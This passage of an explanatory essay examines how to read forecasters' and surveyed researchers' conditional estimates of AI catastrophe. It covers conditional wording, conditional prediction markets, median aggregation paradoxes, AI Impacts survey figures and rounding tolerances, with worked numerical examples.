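The grammar of an "if" sentence can hint at which kind of estimate someone is giving. In 1970, the philosopher Ernest Adams compared "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" with "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". Most people accept the first, because somebody certainly shot Kennedy, but doubt the second. Similarly, "if governments slow AI down" is usually about what we would learn from a slowdown, while "if governments were to slow AI down" suggests a question about its effects. Few people choose their words so carefully in an interview, so it is safer to ask, "Is that the risk if you heard that there had been a slowdown, or if somebody forced one?"

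Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that people could take their questions to be about the effects of an event or about what learning of it would imply. They asked for the risk "conditional on this question resolving positively", and based on the discussions, they believe most participants answered as if they had learned of the event. Xander, for example, would lower his estimate to "maybe 25%" after a year of very rapid economic growth, because such a year would mean that humanity had already lived with AGI, and almost certainly superintelligence, for that long. He wasn't claiming that growth protects people. The institute also notes that a forecaster who heard that the United States had passed AI regulations could become more worried, even if they didn't think the regulations were harmful, because frightening developments might have led to the law.

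Conditional prediction markets have the same problem. These markets trade called-off bets like de Finetti's, so their prices measure ordinary scenario estimates. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2000 that governments adopt a policy when such markets predict better results with it than without it. In the example above, a ticket on catastrophe would cost 20 cents with a slowdown and 1 cent without. A government that followed these prices would never slow down, and the risk would rise from 10.5% to 30.5%.

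Traders who knew that the government would follow the market might no longer treat a slowdown as a sign of danger, and the prices would change by an amount that depends on whether the government knows anything the traders don't. Deciding on a slowdown by coin toss would be a cleaner solution, because traders could learn nothing about the danger from the decision, and the prices should then be 12.5 and 30.5 cents. Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that markets of this kind give traders a proper incentive to be honest only if the decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen. A company can do that when choosing between two website designs, but a government is unlikely to leave an AI treaty to a lottery, even occasionally.

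### Medians of coherent people

A group's figures can fail the range test even if everyone in it has understood the question in the same way and answered coherently. Surveys usually report medians, which cause the same trouble here as they did for Hugo, Irene and Jonas:

| | Risk with a slowdown | Risk without | Weight of a slowdown | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marco | 90% | 10% | 90% | 82% |
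| Nina | 10% | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| Oskar | 10% | 10% | any | 10% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | | 82% |

Marco and Nina each expect the scenario they consider deadly, but they disagree about which one that is. For each scenario, two of the three people give a low risk, so the median for each is 10%. Two of the three expect a catastrophe overall, so the overall median is 82%.

A milder case occurred in the institute's study. In the ten-minute version of the question about dangerous abilities, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 20% if an evaluator found such abilities and 12% if not. The group's median overall estimate was 25% at the start of the study, above both figures, and 20% at the end, equal to the higher one. Almost every individual's estimates were consistent with the law of total probability, so the mismatch comes from combining different people's estimates, and perhaps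 also from people changing their minds during the eight weeks.

Medians don't even have to add up to 100%. The institute also asked participants to divide their probability among 11 possible outcomes by 2100, including "other". The sceptics' medians added up to about 78% and the concerned group's to 91.5%. When the institute asked in which period one of the bad outcomes would first occur, if ever, the sceptics' medians added up to almost 110%.

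Means are better in one respect, because they add up to 100% if each person's probabilities do. Mean scenario estimates can still violate the law of total probability, as Anna and Boris's did. A survey can avoid this by asking for the probability that each scenario *and* a catastrophe both happen, because the means of those answers add up to the mean overall estimate. Publishing each person's answers is better still, because anyone can then check each person's estimates separately.

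### Surveys of AI researchers

The research project AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers, in which it asks people who publish at leading AI conferences about the future of AI. According to Globaia, the newest survey had 1,580 respondents in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in 2026. The median probability of catastrophe was 10%, twice as high as in the 2023 survey, and the question did not include a date.

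That 10% could mislead if treated as one typical researcher's overall estimate and compared with scenario estimates from the same survey. As with Lifland's medians, the mean could be very different, anywhere from 5% to 55%. In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered the general question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Kauk gives a median of 5%, a mean of 16.2% and a middle 90% of answers from 0% to 70%. If somebody compared the mean for one question with the medians for two others, the overall figure could lie outside the range of the scenario figures for that reason alone.

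The wording of the question matters too. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Since 51% is more than half, the median answer to one wording was already at least 10% in 2023. Answers to different wordings in a single survey could therefore differ as much as answers to the two surveys did.

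The 38% comes from a scenario question. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that it is the share who gave at least 10% to an "extremely bad" outcome, assuming that AI can outperform humans at every task. The question asked respondents to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, which probably lowered the probability they gave the worst one. This may explain why the share who reached 10% was no higher under that assumption, even though such AI is presumably more dangerous than what exists now. The comparison does not show whether any one researcher's estimates were incoherent.

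AI Impacts also words its questions differently for different people. It asked some respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when all labour would be fully automated. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that people gave significantly later dates for full automation, as in earlier surveys. The two ideas are close enough that one person who gave very different dates for them would need to explain the difference, but nobody in this survey answered both questions.

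Respondents may also have imagined different scenarios. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, who took part and later regretted it, complains that the survey doesn't make clear what the hypothetical AI can do or when. If one person imagines a slightly better chatbot and another imagines superintelligence, averaging their answers doesn't give an estimate for either scenario.

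One added word can turn an overall question into a scenario question. A survey at a public event at Harvard University used AI Impacts' wording but added "unimpeded" in parentheses. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the extra word among several likely reasons for the difference, along with an audience that had chosen to attend and two years of progress in AI.

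Survey results can also be mistaken for scenario probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario matched reality best. The answer, 23%, looked like the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. A comment under *Introducing LEAP* objected that the survey hadn't asked for a probability, and the institute corrected its report. An expert could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and also certain that progress wouldn't be rapid. Using the 23% as P(S) in the law of total probability would therefore be a mistake, even with the same expert's risk estimates.

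### How much can rounding explain?

Small mismatches may need no explanation beyond round numbers. In a case with two scenarios, the largest gap that rounding can produce between the stated overall estimate and the weighted sum is

error in the overall estimate + error in the scenario estimates + error in the weight × difference between the scenario estimates.

Emma put the chance of AI catastrophe at 35% overall, 10% with a slowdown and 40% without one. She gave a slowdown a 30% chance, so her scenario figures imply 31% overall, four points below the figure she stated. All her figures are multiples of five. If she rounds to the nearest five points, each could be off by 2.5 points, and rounding can explain a gap of up to 5.75 points: 2.5 from the overall figure, 2.5 from the scenario figures and 0.025 × 30 = 0.75 from the weight. Her gap is then no evidence of incoherence. If she rounds to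 the nearest whole point, rounding can explain at most 1.15 points, so she has contradicted herself.

Daniel's overall estimate of 50%, with the same scenario estimates, is harder to excuse. The range test doesn't use the weight, so only the first two errors matter. If he rounds to the nearest five, his overall estimate could be as low as 47.5% and his highest scenario estimate as high as 42.5%, so the overall estimate would still be too high. If he rounds to the nearest ten, both could be 45%, but his figures would fit only if he gave a slowdown no chance.

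Relative rounding error matters more for very low estimates. A sceptic who thinks in powers of ten might say 0.1% for anything between about 0.03% and 0.3%. An overall estimate of 0.1% and two scenario estimates of 0.01% each could all be roundings of about 0.03%, even though they appear to contradict each other by a factor of ten.

Even fewer mismatches are contradictions when people give ranges instead of single figures. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20% overall, 2% to 5% with a slowdown and 20% to 40% without one, and the chance of a slowdown at 40% to 60%. The lowest weighted sum is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2%, and the highest is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 40% = 26%. The overall range lies between these two sums, so the estimates don't contradict each other. They would only if the overall range lay entirely below 9.2% or entirely above 26%.

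A one-sided figure passes the range test even more easily. Evan Hubinger's ">10% within the next decade" fails only if he puts the risk over that decade at 10% or less in every scenario.
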